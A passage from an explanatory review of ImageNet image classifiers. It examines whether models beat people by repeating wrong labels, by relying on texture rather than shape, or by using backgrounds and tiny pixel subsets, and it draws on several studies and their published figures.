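So EVA-02 gives the wrong official label on at least 33% of these images. The share can be at most 66%, because EVA-02 gives a correct answer on 1,396 of the 4,150 images, leaving 2,754 on which it could be repeating the official label. Rounding in the published percentages could shift these counts by a few images.

For GPT-5.4, the same subtraction gives 34,902 − 23,212 − 12,313 = −623. Because the result is negative, correctly labelled images could account for all of the model's matches. The table is therefore consistent with GPT-5.4 repeating no wrong labels, or repeating them on up to 56% of the images.

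Near-synonyms do not explain this result. The new scoring treats pairs like "laptop" and "notebook computer" as interchangeable, so a picture of a laptop labelled "notebook computer" is not among the 4,150. If the official scoring also accepts synonyms, some of the 1,372 answers may be synonyms of the wrong label, which are just as wrong. If it accepts only the exact label, the correctly labelled images supply even fewer matches and the lower limit still holds.

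Answers that repeat a wrong official label can be counted directly using *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, which the same Prague group published in March 2026. For 625 classes, it reports how many answers were right by both the official labels and an earlier version of the new ones. EVA-02 was right by the official labels on 90.13% of 31,250 images and right by both on 84.37%. On the difference, 5.76% or 1,800 images, its answer matched the official label but was wrong by the new one. The scoring accepted any answer on pictures without a valid class, so all 1,800 come from the 2,972 pictures with a valid class but a wrong official label. EVA-02 repeated the wrong label on 61% of those 2,972 pictures.

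The next table puts the limits and the direct counts side by side. All the percentages are calculated from the two papers' published figures.

| Share of wrongly labelled images on which the model gives the wrong official label | Limits, all 1,000 classes | Direct count, 625 classes |
|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | 33–66% | 61% |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 27–65% | 58% |
| SigLIP 2 giant | 14–60% | 48% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0–56% | – |
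| GPT-4o | – | 38% |

GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, repeated the wrong label on 38% of the images, though nobody is known to have trained it to reproduce ImageNet's labels. It may have seen ImageNet pictures during training, but a large part of this agreement probably doesn't come from exposure to the dataset. The gap between GPT-4o's 38% and EVA-02's 61% is therefore more informative than EVA-02's figure alone. Of the answers that were wrong by the new labels, 84% of EVA-02's matched the official label, compared with 61% of GPT-4o's.

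The 1,886 pictures without a valid class show a similar gap. Comparing the scores with and without these pictures shows that EVA-02 gave the official label on about 75% of them and GPT-5.4 on about 40%. These matches aren't necessarily evidence of shortcuts, even though the labeled object isn't in the picture, because a model has to choose some class. For example, ImageNet has no class for compact cameras, so a model shown one might reasonably choose "reflex camera". The official label could easily be the same, because a search for reflex cameras may have returned the picture.

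By the same arithmetic, EVA-02 must have given the official label at least 88% of the time on the 15,279 pictures where that label is one of several valid ones. A random choice among the valid labels would match it at most half the time. Across all 16,666 multi-label pictures, EVA-02 named the largest object 59% of the time and the official one at least 80% of the time, so it doesn't simply name the largest object. Size is a poor guide to what a photograph is about, though, since a T-shirt may take up more room than the sunglasses in a portrait of someone wearing both.

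A small subset comes closer to the test that Tsipras and colleagues ran. In 323 multi-label pictures, the annotators had marked objects of only one class as dominant, meaning that a person notices them immediately. EVA-02 named that class 74% of the time, GPT-5.4 80%, and Gemma 4, an open model from Google, 82%, although the latter two are far less accurate than EVA-02 on ImageNet as a whole. But the language models were instructed to name the dominant object, while EVA-02 was trained to give the official label.

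### Where the agreement comes from

Some of the official labels that researchers count as wrong are probably right. In March 2026 the Prague group had annotators recheck pictures on which GPT-4o disagreed with the group's corrections. Where a single new label had replaced the official one, the annotators rejected the replacement entirely in 50.6% of these disputed cases. The 2020 annotators' corrections held up no better in the August paper. On 1,327 pictures, those annotators had seen one object and given it a different name from the official one. EVA-02 scored 16% on these pictures by the 2020 labels and 77% by the new ones, while GPT-5.4 went from 29% to 58%. EVA-02 therefore appears to repeat bad official labels when scored by the 2020 labels, but is more accurate than GPT-5.4 when scored by the new ones. The comparison is not entirely neutral, because ReImageNet's annotators saw suggestions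 from models while they worked.

Confusing similar-looking classes can also produce agreement with a wrong label. Anyone who mistakes the sidewinder from Utah for a Saharan horned viper gives the official label without knowing anything about ImageNet. Karpathy's error rate was 5.1% with five guesses per image. If about 12% of the labels in the test set are wrong too, his guesses must have included the wrong label on more than half of those images. Five guesses leave plenty of room for naming similar classes, so his agreement is less striking than EVA-02's, which came from single guesses, but it does show that a person can agree with many wrong labels.

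The direct count of March 2026 leaves out most wild animals, so look-alike species other than dogs can explain only a little of it. The same paper tests look-alikes separately on four classes from the weasel family, which an expert had relabelled. On the 112 pictures where the expert confirmed the official label, EVA-02 scored 90% and SigLIP 2 giant 93%. On the 47 where the expert rejected it, EVA-02 scored 57% and SigLIP 2 giant 89%. SigLIP 2 giant got 42 of these 47 right, so most of the pictures contained enough information for the correct answer, and the animals were not simply too similar to tell apart.

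EVA-02's extra errors probably come from its training labels. The class "black-footed ferret" is meant for an endangered wild species, but almost all its validation pictures show domestic ferrets. Only about a third of the "polecat" pictures show the European polecat, the ferret's wild ancestor. If the training pictures are mislabeled in similar ways, a network trained on them learns to give domestic ferrets several different labels. EVA-02 correctly identified 60% of the domestic ferrets according to the expert's labels, and SigLIP 2 giant identified 91%. SigLIP 2 chooses among written class names, and the researchers had corrected this one to "domestic ferret", which probably helped.

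Whether this counts as a shortcut depends on what the network learned. ImageNet uses some words in unusual ways. For example, "tiger cat" covers striped tabbies, small wild cats called oncillas, and tigers, while the pictures for "ear", which officially means a spike of grain, mostly show corn cobs. A network that follows this usage can still recognise the object but give it the wrong name. People who study ImageNet's example pictures, as the trained labellers of 2020 did, can pick up the same habits. But when two classes both contain domestic ferrets, the animal alone is not enough to tell which label a picture got. A network that guesses the label better than chance must be using something else, such as the surroundings, and neither paper tests for that.

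Wrong training labels could cause mistakes even on correctly labelled images, such as one of a suspension bridge. GPT-4o called it a steel arch bridge, while SigLIP 2 giant and the language model Qwen3-VL answered correctly. EfficientNetV2, EfficientNet-L2 and EVA-02, which all learned from ImageNet's labels, answered "pier". If the training set contains many bridges labelled "pier", as at least one validation picture suggests, these models may have learned an answer that is scored as correct on similarly mislabelled pictures but is wrong here.

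The effect on the overall score is modest. In the direct count, matching wrong labels contributed 5.8 percentage points to EVA-02's official accuracy, 4.5 to SigLIP 2 giant's and 3.6 to GPT-4o's. If the other two models matched wrong labels only because classes look alike or the corrections were mistaken, training on ImageNet's labels gave EVA-02 about 1 to 2 extra points. This estimate is rough because the three models also differ in accuracy, but a gain of that size can change the order of the top models on a leaderboard. Learning the wrong labels would have helped much less in the 2020 and 2022 comparisons with trained people, which used multi-label accuracy and gave no credit for repeating a label that reviewers had found wrong.

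## Experiments that separate shape from texture

Any shortcut that helped classifiers beat trained people under multi-label scoring must have produced correct labels. The possible shortcut researchers have studied most is texture, the surface pattern of an object. A network might recognise a cat from a patch of fur, whereas people mostly go by its shape. Researchers can't tell from ordinary photographs which cue a network uses, because a photographed cat has both.

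Researchers have separated shape from texture in several ways, which measure different things. Combining the shape of one object with the texture of another shows which cue a classifier prefers. Weakening one cue in an otherwise normal picture shows how much the classifier depends on it. Presenting one cue alone tests whether the classifier can use it at all.

### How to give a cat the skin of an elephant

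In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) used cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. They made the images with style transfer, which uses a trained network to repaint one picture with the surface pattern of another.

1. The network processes a photograph of a cat. Each of its filters responds more or less strongly at each position in the picture. The responses in a deep layer record which contours are where, and they serve as the target for shape.
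2. The network processes a close-up of elephant skin. For every pair of filters i and j, the program multiplies their responses at each position k and adds up the products: G_ij = Σ_k F_ik F_jk. These sums record which small features occur together but not where they occur, and they serve as the target for texture.
3. The program takes a third picture, which can be random noise, and adjusts its pixels until its deep responses resemble those of the cat and its sums resemble those of the elephant skin.

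Geirhos and colleagues used 160 pictures of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, from 16 everyday categories such as cat, car and bottle. Manufactured objects often have no distinctive surface, so the texture for "bottle" was a picture of many bottles side by side. The researchers kept only pictures classified correctly by all four networks they planned to test. They combined these into 1,280 images, of which 1,200 paired an object with a texture from a different category and 80 paired it with a texture from its own.

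The usual score for such a test is

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers).

Suppose a classifier labels 100 images of cats with elephant skin: 11 as "cat", 39 as "elephant" and 50 as something else. Its shape bias is 11 / (11 + 39) = 22%. The 50 other labels do not affect the score.

### People and networks under conflict

Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second, followed by a burst of visual noise, and then clicked one of 16 icons. They were told there was no right or wrong answer. The participants' shape bias was 95.9%. ResNet-50, a 2015 convolutional network that researchers still use as a standard test case, had a shape bias of 22.1%. Among older networks, the figure was 17.2% for VGG-16, 31.2% for GoogLeNet and 42.9% for AlexNet.

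Two more groups of ten people saw the same images with different instructions. Those told to name the shape answered almost exactly like people given neutral instructions. Those told to ignore the shape and name the texture still showed a substantial shape bias. Geirhos and colleagues took this as a sign that people find shape very hard to ignore.

The networks' preference for texture does not seem to come from how ImageNet's makers collected their pictures, because a network trained on Open Images, a different collection of photographs, had a similar preference. ResNet-50 scored well below all five of the labellers that Shankar and colleagues tested, so it had no lead over people that this preference could explain.

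### Training on repainted photographs

A network's preference for texture could come from its design or from the images it was trained on. To find out which, Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434. In the resulting dataset, Stylized-ImageNet, a lemur keeps its outline but has brushstrokes for fur, so its texture no longer indicates its class. A network limited to patches of 9 × 9 pixels reached a top-5 accuracy of 70.0% on ordinary ImageNet but only 10.0% on Stylized-ImageNet, which suggests that the repainting removed most of the useful texture.

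A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had a shape bias of 81%. Its design was the same as before, so the training pictures must account for most of the difference.

The next table shows how training on different pictures affected accuracy on ordinary ImageNet. The last column gives an error score for photographs with 15 kinds of damage, such as noise, blur and fog, where lower is better.

| ResNet-50 trained on | Top-1 (%) | Top-5 (%) | Errors on damaged photographs |
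|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.13 | 92.86 | 76.7 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 60.18 | 82.62 | 77.3 |
| Both | 74.59 | 92.14 | 69.3 |
| Both, then ImageNet again | 76.72 | 93.28 | 73.8 |

The network trained on repainted pictures lost 16 points of top-1 accuracy. It also had to switch from pictures that look like paintings to ordinary photographs, so the drop doesn't cleanly measure how much texture contributes to an ImageNet score. But the network had learned to do without natural textures and still classified 60% of the photographs correctly among 1,000 classes, so ImageNet pictures contain a lot of information besides texture.

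The paper's full title adds that increasing shape bias improves accuracy and robustness, but the table supports this less well than it may seem to. The most accurate network scored 0.6 points higher than the ordinary one, but it also had more rounds of training. The network with the reported shape bias of 81% was trained only on repainted pictures. It was the least accurate of the four and did no better than the ordinary one on the damaged photographs, though it coped better with most of the distortions in a second test. Training on both kinds of pictures helped most with damage, but greater variety in the training set could explain that without any change in shape bias. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, cite later work by Mummadi and colleagues that suggests the same.

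Much milder changes to the training pictures also affect shape bias. Most networks learn from altered copies of their training photographs, which is called data augmentation. Burgert and colleagues report that Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), found that blurring the pictures and changing how they were cropped increased shape bias more than changing the network's architecture did. A random crop may show only the flank of a cat, which helps the network learn to recognise fur but not the cat's outline.

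### Silhouettes, glass figurines and serrated edges

A high shape bias does not show that a network uses the whole outline of an object. Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, first tested networks on silhouettes filled with the surface of another object, such as a teapot with the dimples of a golf ball. Shape had some influence when the silhouette showed a manufactured object, but little or none when it showed an animal. In further tests without the misleading texture, the networks recognised some plain black silhouettes but could not name glass figurines or outline drawings. An earlier study by Kubilius and colleagues had found an accuracy of about 40% on silhouettes, according to *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks* (2023).

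To see what the networks used in the silhouettes they got right, Baker and colleagues altered the silhouettes in two ways. In one experiment they rearranged the parts of each object, which destroyed its overall form but kept many of the local edges. Human accuracy fell to 28%, while the networks gave the same answers as before. In the other they kept the overall form and added tiny serrations along the contour. People had no difficulty with these, but the networks fell below chance, according to the summary in *Hierarchical abstraction drives human-like 3-D shape processing in deep learning models* (2026). The networks were evidently using shape, but in short stretches of contour. In *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape*, Baker and Elder (2022) similarly found that breaking up the arrangement of animal silhouettes hurt people's performance but not the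 networks'.

The shape bias of 81% after stylised training could therefore also rest on local contours. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for this in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*. They compared how well models did on each class in different kinds of images. Success in naming the shape in cue-conflict images correlated mainly with success on edge drawings, and did not correlate with success on silhouettes.

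This distinction also matters to the continuing dispute about whether training can fix texture bias. Kayyam (2026) argues in *CNNs Don't See Shape* that the bias comes from the architecture of convolutional networks and that more data or augmentation will not remove it. If the claim is about preferences in the cue-conflict test, it is hard to reconcile with the jump from 22% to 81% in a network of unchanged design. It is more plausible as a claim about overall form, because a network can make that jump without learning to use a whole outline.

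### Does the cue-conflict test favour texture?

Burgert and colleagues argue that the cue-conflict test pushes networks towards texture and people towards shape.

One of their objections is that style transfer matches sums taken over the whole picture, so it puts elephant skin on the white space around the cat as well as on the cat itself. The texture then covers far more of the image than the shape does. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) tested this effect directly by turning the background of cue-conflict images white and then restoring it bit by bit. ResNet-50 chose texture more often as the background grew stronger. Its preference for texture also grew with the size of the object on a white background. Doubling a cat's width doubles the length of its outline but quadruples the area of its fur. Geirhos and colleagues had run a related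 control in which they cut textures out along a silhouette and left the rest white. The networks' texture bias was less pronounced on those images, although the researchers considered them harder to interpret.

The texture cue also contains small shapes. The "clock" texture is an image of many clocks, and parts of their contours can survive style transfer. If a network recognises a dial and answers "clock", that counts as a texture answer even though the network may have used shape. This objection fits what Baker and colleagues had found about short stretches of contour. A shape bias of 22% may show that ResNet-50 relies more on small features than on large ones, whether or not those small features are textures.

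The human score of 95.9% may also be inflated. Participants answered by clicking on icons that showed silhouettes of the categories, which could have nudged them towards shape when they were unsure. The size of any such effect is unknown.

Kim and colleagues also object to the formula for shape bias. A model that names the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% has a shape bias of 80%, and so does one that names them in 80% and 20%, although the second recognises both cues far more often. A model can also gain shape bias by getting worse at recognising textures.

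The measured shape bias also depends on which answers the test permits. A network trained on ImageNet chooses among 1,000 classes, but the cue-conflict test considers only a few. If the network's first three guesses are "rabbit", "cat" and "dog" and the test does not allow "rabbit", the test records its answer as "cat". With all classes allowed, the convolutional networks that Kim and colleagues tested named the shape in 4% of the cue-conflict images on average and the texture in 21%. With restricted answers, the figures were 20% and 30%. Putting these averages into the formula gives a shape bias of 16% with all classes allowed and 40% with restricted answers, for the same networks and images. Under either rule, the networks named neither cue in at least about half of the images.

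People have trouble with these images as well. Kim and colleagues asked 88 participants to name either the shape or the texture and measured how much they agreed, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. In cue-conflict images, agreement was 0.73 for shapes but only 0.29 for textures. This suggests another reason why people kept naming the shape when Geirhos and colleagues told them to name the texture. They may often have been unable to tell what the texture was.

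As a replacement, Kim and colleagues built a set of 6,000 pictures in 20 categories and edited them to show either a clean shape or a clean texture. They scored each cue separately, by how high the model ranked the right class in the full list. Convolutional networks recognised 46% of the shapes and 63% of the textures on average, so they can use shape much more often than 4% of the time when the shape is clear. The shapes and textures come from different categories, such as hourglasses for shape and strawberries for texture, so the gap between the two figures does not show that the networks are better at texture.

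### Taking away one cue at a time

Instead of making the cues compete, Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue and measured how much of its original accuracy a model or person kept. They took 50 photographs from each of 16 categories, mostly ones that a ResNet-50 had classified with great confidence, and altered them in four ways:

- To disrupt the overall shape, they cut each picture into a grid of 3 × 3 tiles and shuffled the tiles.
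- To disrupt local shape as well, they did the same with 6 × 6 tiles, each about 37 pixels wide.
- To weaken texture, they applied a filter that smooths surfaces but largely preserves edges.
- To remove colour, they converted the picture to greyscale.

Twenty people took part. They saw each picture for a fifth of a second, as in the older study, but chose from an alphabetical list of names instead of icons and could answer "not clear". The table shows the percentage of their original accuracy that people and some of the networks kept. The "modern recipe" for ResNet-50 uses stronger augmentation and longer training. DeiT is a transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of a picture starting in its first layer, and CLIP is a transformer that learned to match pictures with text.

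| | Accuracy on originals | Kept with 3 × 3 tiles | Kept with 6 × 6 tiles | Kept with less texture | Kept without colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.9 | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, standard | 95.4 | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern recipe | 93.1 | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| EfficientNet | 85.6 | 87 | 24 | 89 | 99 |
| DeiT | 93.2 | 94 | 73 | 93 | 97 |
| CLIP | 93.6 | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

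The standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when Burgert and colleagues removed texture from the images, but only 28% when they shuffled small tiles of each image. Shuffling preserves the texture inside each tile, such as fur, so a network that relied only on texture should have kept most of its accuracy. They conclude that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape and have no inherent texture bias.

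Their evidence for the importance of local shape is better than their evidence against texture. They checked their methods by measuring fine detail and edges. Shuffling 6 × 6 tiles left only about 18% of the measured shape, but the smoothing filter, at nearly the same setting, left about 52% of the measured texture. Shuffling therefore removed much more shape than smoothing removed texture, so the 28% and the 80% are not directly comparable. Shuffling also creates a grid of sharp false edges, which could cause errors unrelated to the missing shape. The researchers acknowledge these limits.

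Even with the mild loss of texture, the standard ResNet-50 lost a fifth of its accuracy while people lost 2%, so by this test too the network depended more on surface detail than people did. The modern recipe reduced the difference without changing the architecture, which agrees with what Hermann and colleagues found about augmentation. Part of the improvement under shuffling may come from training on similar images, though, since some modern augmentations blank out squares of the training pictures. Newer designs don't always do better either. With 6 × 6 tiles, EfficientNet, from 2019, did worse than the standard ResNet-50.

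### Newer models and outlines filled with crosses

CLIP came closest to people in the table. Burgert and colleagues suggest that learning from text makes a model focus more on a picture's meaning and less on its low-level details. They also cite *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2025) for the finding that models combining vision and language use shape in a more human-like way. But in the table, CLIP is similar to people in how well it copes when shape is disrupted. A model could match people on that and still be much worse at recognising an object from its shape alone.

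In an *iScience* study reported by Deutschlandfunk's *Studie* (2026), Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University compared people with more than 200 networks of many designs. They altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories. Some became black silhouettes, and others showed a pattern such as fur without an outline. A third group showed many small objects filling the picture, which kept the inner details but destroyed the typical outline. When only the silhouette could identify the object, the networks were consistently worse than people. No network reproduced the human pattern of results across all the conditions.

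In a follow-up experiment, the researchers filled the outlines of animals and objects with small crosses. People still named them easily, but most models failed completely and mistook cats and butterflies for crossword puzzles, window gratings, chain mail or roundworms, according to dpa-AFX's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen*. The plain black silhouettes are better evidence about ability because they contain no competing texture. A field of small crosses looks a little like chain mail, so these pictures again set texture against shape, and a model that answers "chain mail" might have been able to recognize the cat.

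Networks trained on photographs may fail on silhouettes simply because they look so unfamiliar, as Geirhos and colleagues pointed out in 2018. This explanation is probably less convincing for models trained on huge collections of web pictures, which include plenty of logos and clip art. In the new study, dpa-AFX reports, models trained on both images and text had more human-like accuracy overall, but they lost this advantage when the overall form was disrupted or had to be judged in isolation. The result for disrupted form fits poorly with CLIP's result after shuffling. However, the two studies disrupted form in different ways, and a model that can classify shuffled tiles may still fail on a picture full of small copies.

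*Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) shows that networks can favor shape over texture yet recognize shape much less accurately than people do. Its images combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. When only the external contour conveyed the shape, five leading networks named the shape correctly in 35% of trials and the texture in 27%. That is a shape bias of 56%, a slight preference for shape. People got 87% right when asked to name the shape and 56% when asked to name the texture. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the networks, which received no instruction about which cue to name. But their correct shape and texture answers together came to only about 61%, well short of people's 87% for shape alone.

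### Is texture a shortcut?

Geirhos and colleagues suggested that networks trained on ImageNet may be taking a shortcut, and asked, "If textures are sufficient, why should a CNN learn much else?" Whether relying on texture counts as a shortcut depends on where texture stops predicting class. Fur is a sign of a cat in other photograph collections too, so a network's preference for fur in a laboratory image does not show that it relies on a correlation peculiar to ImageNet.

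Some ordinary pictures, however, show an object's shape without its usual texture. Statues, toys, drawings and glass ornaments can have the shape of an animal without its surface, and an object against a bright sky may be visible only as a silhouette. Drawings and statues misled GoogLeNet but not Karpathy. A rule that uses texture alone fails on such pictures, so it is a shortcut as Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues define the word, but a rule that uses both texture and shape need not be one. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) argues that forcing a choice between shape and texture is artificial and that robust vision will need both.

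Whether relying on texture is a shortcut also depends on the class. Kim and colleagues name honeycomb and dishrag as classes that people can recognise from small patches of surface, and for these classes texture is as valid an intended feature as any other. Burgert and colleagues found that networks depended on texture much more in aerial photographs, whose classes include fields and residential areas, than in everyday photographs. The surface of a teapot or a car is mostly decorative, so a network that relied on it would be using a shortcut.

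The best classifiers overtook people at telling apart breeds and species, but experts may also rely on surface features for this, such as the coat, which helps to distinguish one terrier from another. The experiments with people described above mostly used categories such as cat, car and bottle, which people name almost perfectly in normal photographs, so they don't show which cues gave the classifiers their lead. A picture with the coat of a Norfolk terrier on the body of a different breed would test that more directly than a cat with the skin of an elephant.

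## Experiments that remove the object or most of the image

An animal's coat is part of the animal, but a classifier that still gives the right label after researchers have cut the animal out of the photograph must be using something else. Several groups have run tests of this sort, removing the object, removing nearly all of the image, or building classifiers that could use only tiny pieces of it.

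High accuracy on images with the object or most of the content removed shows that what remains can predict the label, but not that ordinary classifiers use it. If a classifier trained on whole images still does well on these, it has at least learned to respond to what remains, though it may not rely on it when the object is visible. To test whether it does, researchers have to keep the object in the image and change the rest.

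### Classifying by small patches

In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) modified ResNet-50 to build BagNets, networks that ignore how the parts of an image fit together.

1. The network examines every square patch of a fixed size, such as 33 × 33 pixels in a picture of 224 × 224.
2. It describes each patch with 2,048 numbers and converts them into a score for each of the 1,000 classes. Nothing outside the patch affects these scores.
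3. It averages the scores over all P patches: score(c) = (1/P) Σ_p s_c(p), where s_c(p) is the score of patch p for class c.
4. It answers with the class that has the highest average.

The average does not depend on where the patches are in the image. Brendel and Bethge remark that five loose wheels would give such a network more evidence for a bicycle than a photograph of a bicycle would.

The table shows how well this works. Its figures for the smallest patches and the whole picture come from Geirhos and colleagues, who used the 9-pixel version in their tests with repainted photographs.

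| What the network can combine | Share of the picture | Top-5 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 9 × 9 patches | 0.16% | 70.0 |
| 17 × 17 patches | 0.6% | 80.5 |
| 33 × 33 patches | 2.2% | 87.6 |
| Whole picture (ResNet-50) | 100% | 92.9 |

A classifier can therefore get most ImageNet pictures right under the top-5 rule without information about overall shape, but it can't beat people that way. The best BagNet missed 12.4% of the pictures, more than twice Karpathy's error rate.

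Because the scores add up, anyone can check which patches produced an answer. Most of the evidence came from the objects themselves. The networks recognised flamingos by their beaks and a groom by the place where the suit meets the neck, and they largely ignored the forest behind a deer. But for the tench, a large fish, they often relied on human fingers in front of a greenish background. People who catch a tench like to hold it up for the camera, so fingers are a spurious feature that predicts the label well.

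Ordinary networks resemble BagNets to different degrees. Brendel and Bethge scrambled pictures with a method that preserves small features but loses their arrangement. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although the scrambled pictures are much harder for people to recognize. When they covered several parts of a picture that were more than about 30 pixels apart, the effect on VGG-16 was close to the sum of the effects of covering each part alone, as it would be in a BagNet. Deeper and more accurate networks followed this pattern less closely. That fits the later finding by Burgert and colleagues that a standard ResNet-50 lost most of its accuracy when small tiles were shuffled.

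### Backgrounds without objects

In *Noise or Signal* (2020), Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues grouped 370 ImageNet classes into nine broad ones, such as dog, bird, vehicle and fish, so random guessing would be right 11% of the time. They removed each object by covering the box around it with copies of a strip of the background. Networks trained only on these pictures named the missing object's class about 40–50% of the time.

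A little of this comes from the covered box, whose size and shape give some information about the object inside. A network trained only on objects against black, with no backgrounds to learn from, still scored about 23% on the background pictures. Even so, backgrounds clearly carry a lot of information about these broad classes.

Xiao and colleagues cut out objects and pasted them onto other backgrounds to test whether networks use the background when the object is present. Pasting leaves rough edges, which can themselves cause errors, so they compared objects on a new background from the same class with objects on a background from a random class. Both kinds of image have rough edges, so the difference in accuracy measures the effect of the background's class. The table gives accuracy in percent for two ResNet-50 networks, one trained on the full 1,000 classes and the other on the nine broad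 classes.

| Test pictures | Trained on 1,000 classes | Trained on 9 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 96.2 | 96.3 |
| Background alone | 17.8 | 43.6 |
| Object on a background from its own class | 82.3 | 89.9 |
| Object on a background from a random class | 76.3 | 75.6 |
| Gap between the last two | 6.0 | 14.3 |

The two networks are equally accurate on the original photographs, but the one trained on nine classes depends far more on backgrounds than the ImageNet one, even though the background signal was available to both. It would therefore be misleading to judge how much ordinary ImageNet models rely on backgrounds by how much a specially trained network can extract from them.

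Xiao and colleagues could not fully explain the difference. One guess was that a network has to rely more on the object to tell similar classes apart. But when they trained networks on the same pictures sorted into 144 narrow classes instead of nine broad ones, the gap shrank by only 2.3 points, to 13.3. Adding more training pictures barely changed the gap.

Two of the paper's other figures are less alarming than they sound. The 35% of pictures for which networks "require" the background are those that a network got right in the original but wrong when the object was on a random background. They therefore include errors caused by the rough edges, and the network was trained on the smaller nine-class dataset. The other figure is that 87.5% of the objects had at least one background that made a network answer with the background's class. This was found by searching for the worst background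 for each object, and a random background causes far fewer errors.

Among the ImageNet models that Xiao and colleagues tested, the more accurate ones extracted more information from backgrounds but were misled by them less often. They classified more images correctly from the background alone, yet had a smaller gap in the pasting test. The gap was 13.6 points for the weakest of the five models in the main comparison and 7.8 for the strongest. Better models apparently learned more about backgrounds and even more about objects, so a misleading background changed fewer of their answers. These results are from 2020, and the trend may not hold for later models.

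### Backgrounds that fit less and less

In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) ran similar tests on 35 newer and older models, using ImageNet's full list of classes. They removed objects from 1,137 validation images using a program that fills the hole with plausible scenery, and inspected every result. Six representative models still named the missing object's class 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. About a quarter of their wrong answers were among the 25 classes most similar to the right one.

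This is a stronger background signal than the 17.8% in the older test, which had only nine classes. Much of the difference probably comes from how the images were made, because copying one strip across the hole destroys more of the scene than using a program to fill it in. But the program might add clues of its own. Xiao and colleagues had avoided such programs because one might learn to repair a damaged flower by painting an insect on it.

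Bersch and colleagues then pasted objects into backgrounds from classes that were more or less similar to the object's own, measuring similarity by how ten trained classifiers represent the classes. Accuracy fell steadily as the background became less related to the object, by about 9 to 19 percentage points from the most to the least similar backgrounds. All 35 models, including CLIP, followed this trend. It remained when they accounted for the object's size, position and edge sharpness. Some backgrounds, mostly scenes with people or human-made things, had the opposite effect, with accuracy rising as they became less related to the object.

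The models scored about 12 to 16 points lower when objects were shown on plain black, white or noisy backgrounds than on the original photographs. They kept most of their accuracy without any scenery, but the loss is many times larger than any classifier's lead over people. Some of the loss may come from the strangeness of the images, since photographs never show a bird on a plain black background, so it doesn't measure how much the background contributes to the ordinary score.

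Inside one transformer, ViT-B/16, the researchers found that many patches in some misclassified pictures still indicated the right class. The right class was among the network's top five in 98.7% of these cases. A rule that promoted the second-best class when its evidence was concentrated in one place raised accuracy by 5.7 points, although the researchers chose the rule on the same pictures they used to test it. So in at least some of these errors, the network recognised the object but the background outweighed it.

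### Deleting pixels until almost nothing is left

In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2021), Carter, Jain and colleagues looked for the smallest part of an image that a network still classifies with high confidence.

1. The network classifies the whole picture, and the program notes the answer and the network's confidence in it.
2. The program tries masking each remaining pixel in turn, and permanently masks the one whose loss reduces the confidence least.
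3. It repeats this until few pixels remain. The smallest final set that keeps the confidence above a chosen level is called a sufficient input subset.

They ran this mainly on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32 × 32 pixel pictures in ten classes. In most cases, fewer than 5% of the pixels (about 51 of 1,024) were enough for 99% confidence. They then kept 5% of the pixels in every picture and tested the original networks, new networks trained on these reduced pictures, and four people. The table gives accuracy in percent.

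| | Whole pictures | Chosen 5%, original network | Chosen 5%, new network | Random 5%, new network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 50.3 |
| ResNet18 | 95.2 | 94.8 | 95.0 | 51.3 |
| VGG16 | 93.7 | 93.3 | 92.6 | 53.7 |
| People | about 94 | 19.2 | – | – |

The human score for whole pictures comes from earlier work. The four participants saw 100 pictures that the networks had classified correctly and confidently, and they had no practice with masked pictures. That put them at a disadvantage, but the original networks had no such practice either. What remains of a masked picture looks like scattered dots to a person.

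The accuracy of the new networks is weaker evidence than it seems, because the choice of pixels can reveal the class. Suppose a program kept the top row of every picture it classified as a cat and the bottom row of every picture it classified as a dog. A new network could learn to tell the classes apart from the position of the remaining pixels alone. The real selection is less crude, but it was also made by a network that had already classified the whole picture. Randomly chosen pixels can't reveal the class through their position, and networks trained on them still got about half the pictures right, far above the 10% expected from guessing.

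The remnants also worked much better for the network used to select them than for other networks. One ResNet18 classified its own remnants with 94.8% accuracy, but a second ResNet18, which differed only in its random starting values, classified the same remnants with 25.8% accuracy, so the two networks must respond to different details. Carter and colleagues conclude that many different patterns in the data predict the labels and that training does not determine which of them a network will learn.

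For ImageNet, Carter and colleagues needed a faster method, which estimates the importance of all pixels at once and masks many per step. They applied it to Inception v3, which has a top-1 accuracy of 77.5%. On average, 9% of an image was enough for 90% confidence. The remaining pixels outlined the plate and the table in a picture of a pizza, included bamboo in one of a giant panda, and lay in the sky in one of a traffic light. New networks trained on 10% of the pixels reached 71.4% accuracy, though the same objection about leaks applies. The team did not test people on the reduced ImageNet images, so the human score of 19.2% applies only to CIFAR-10.

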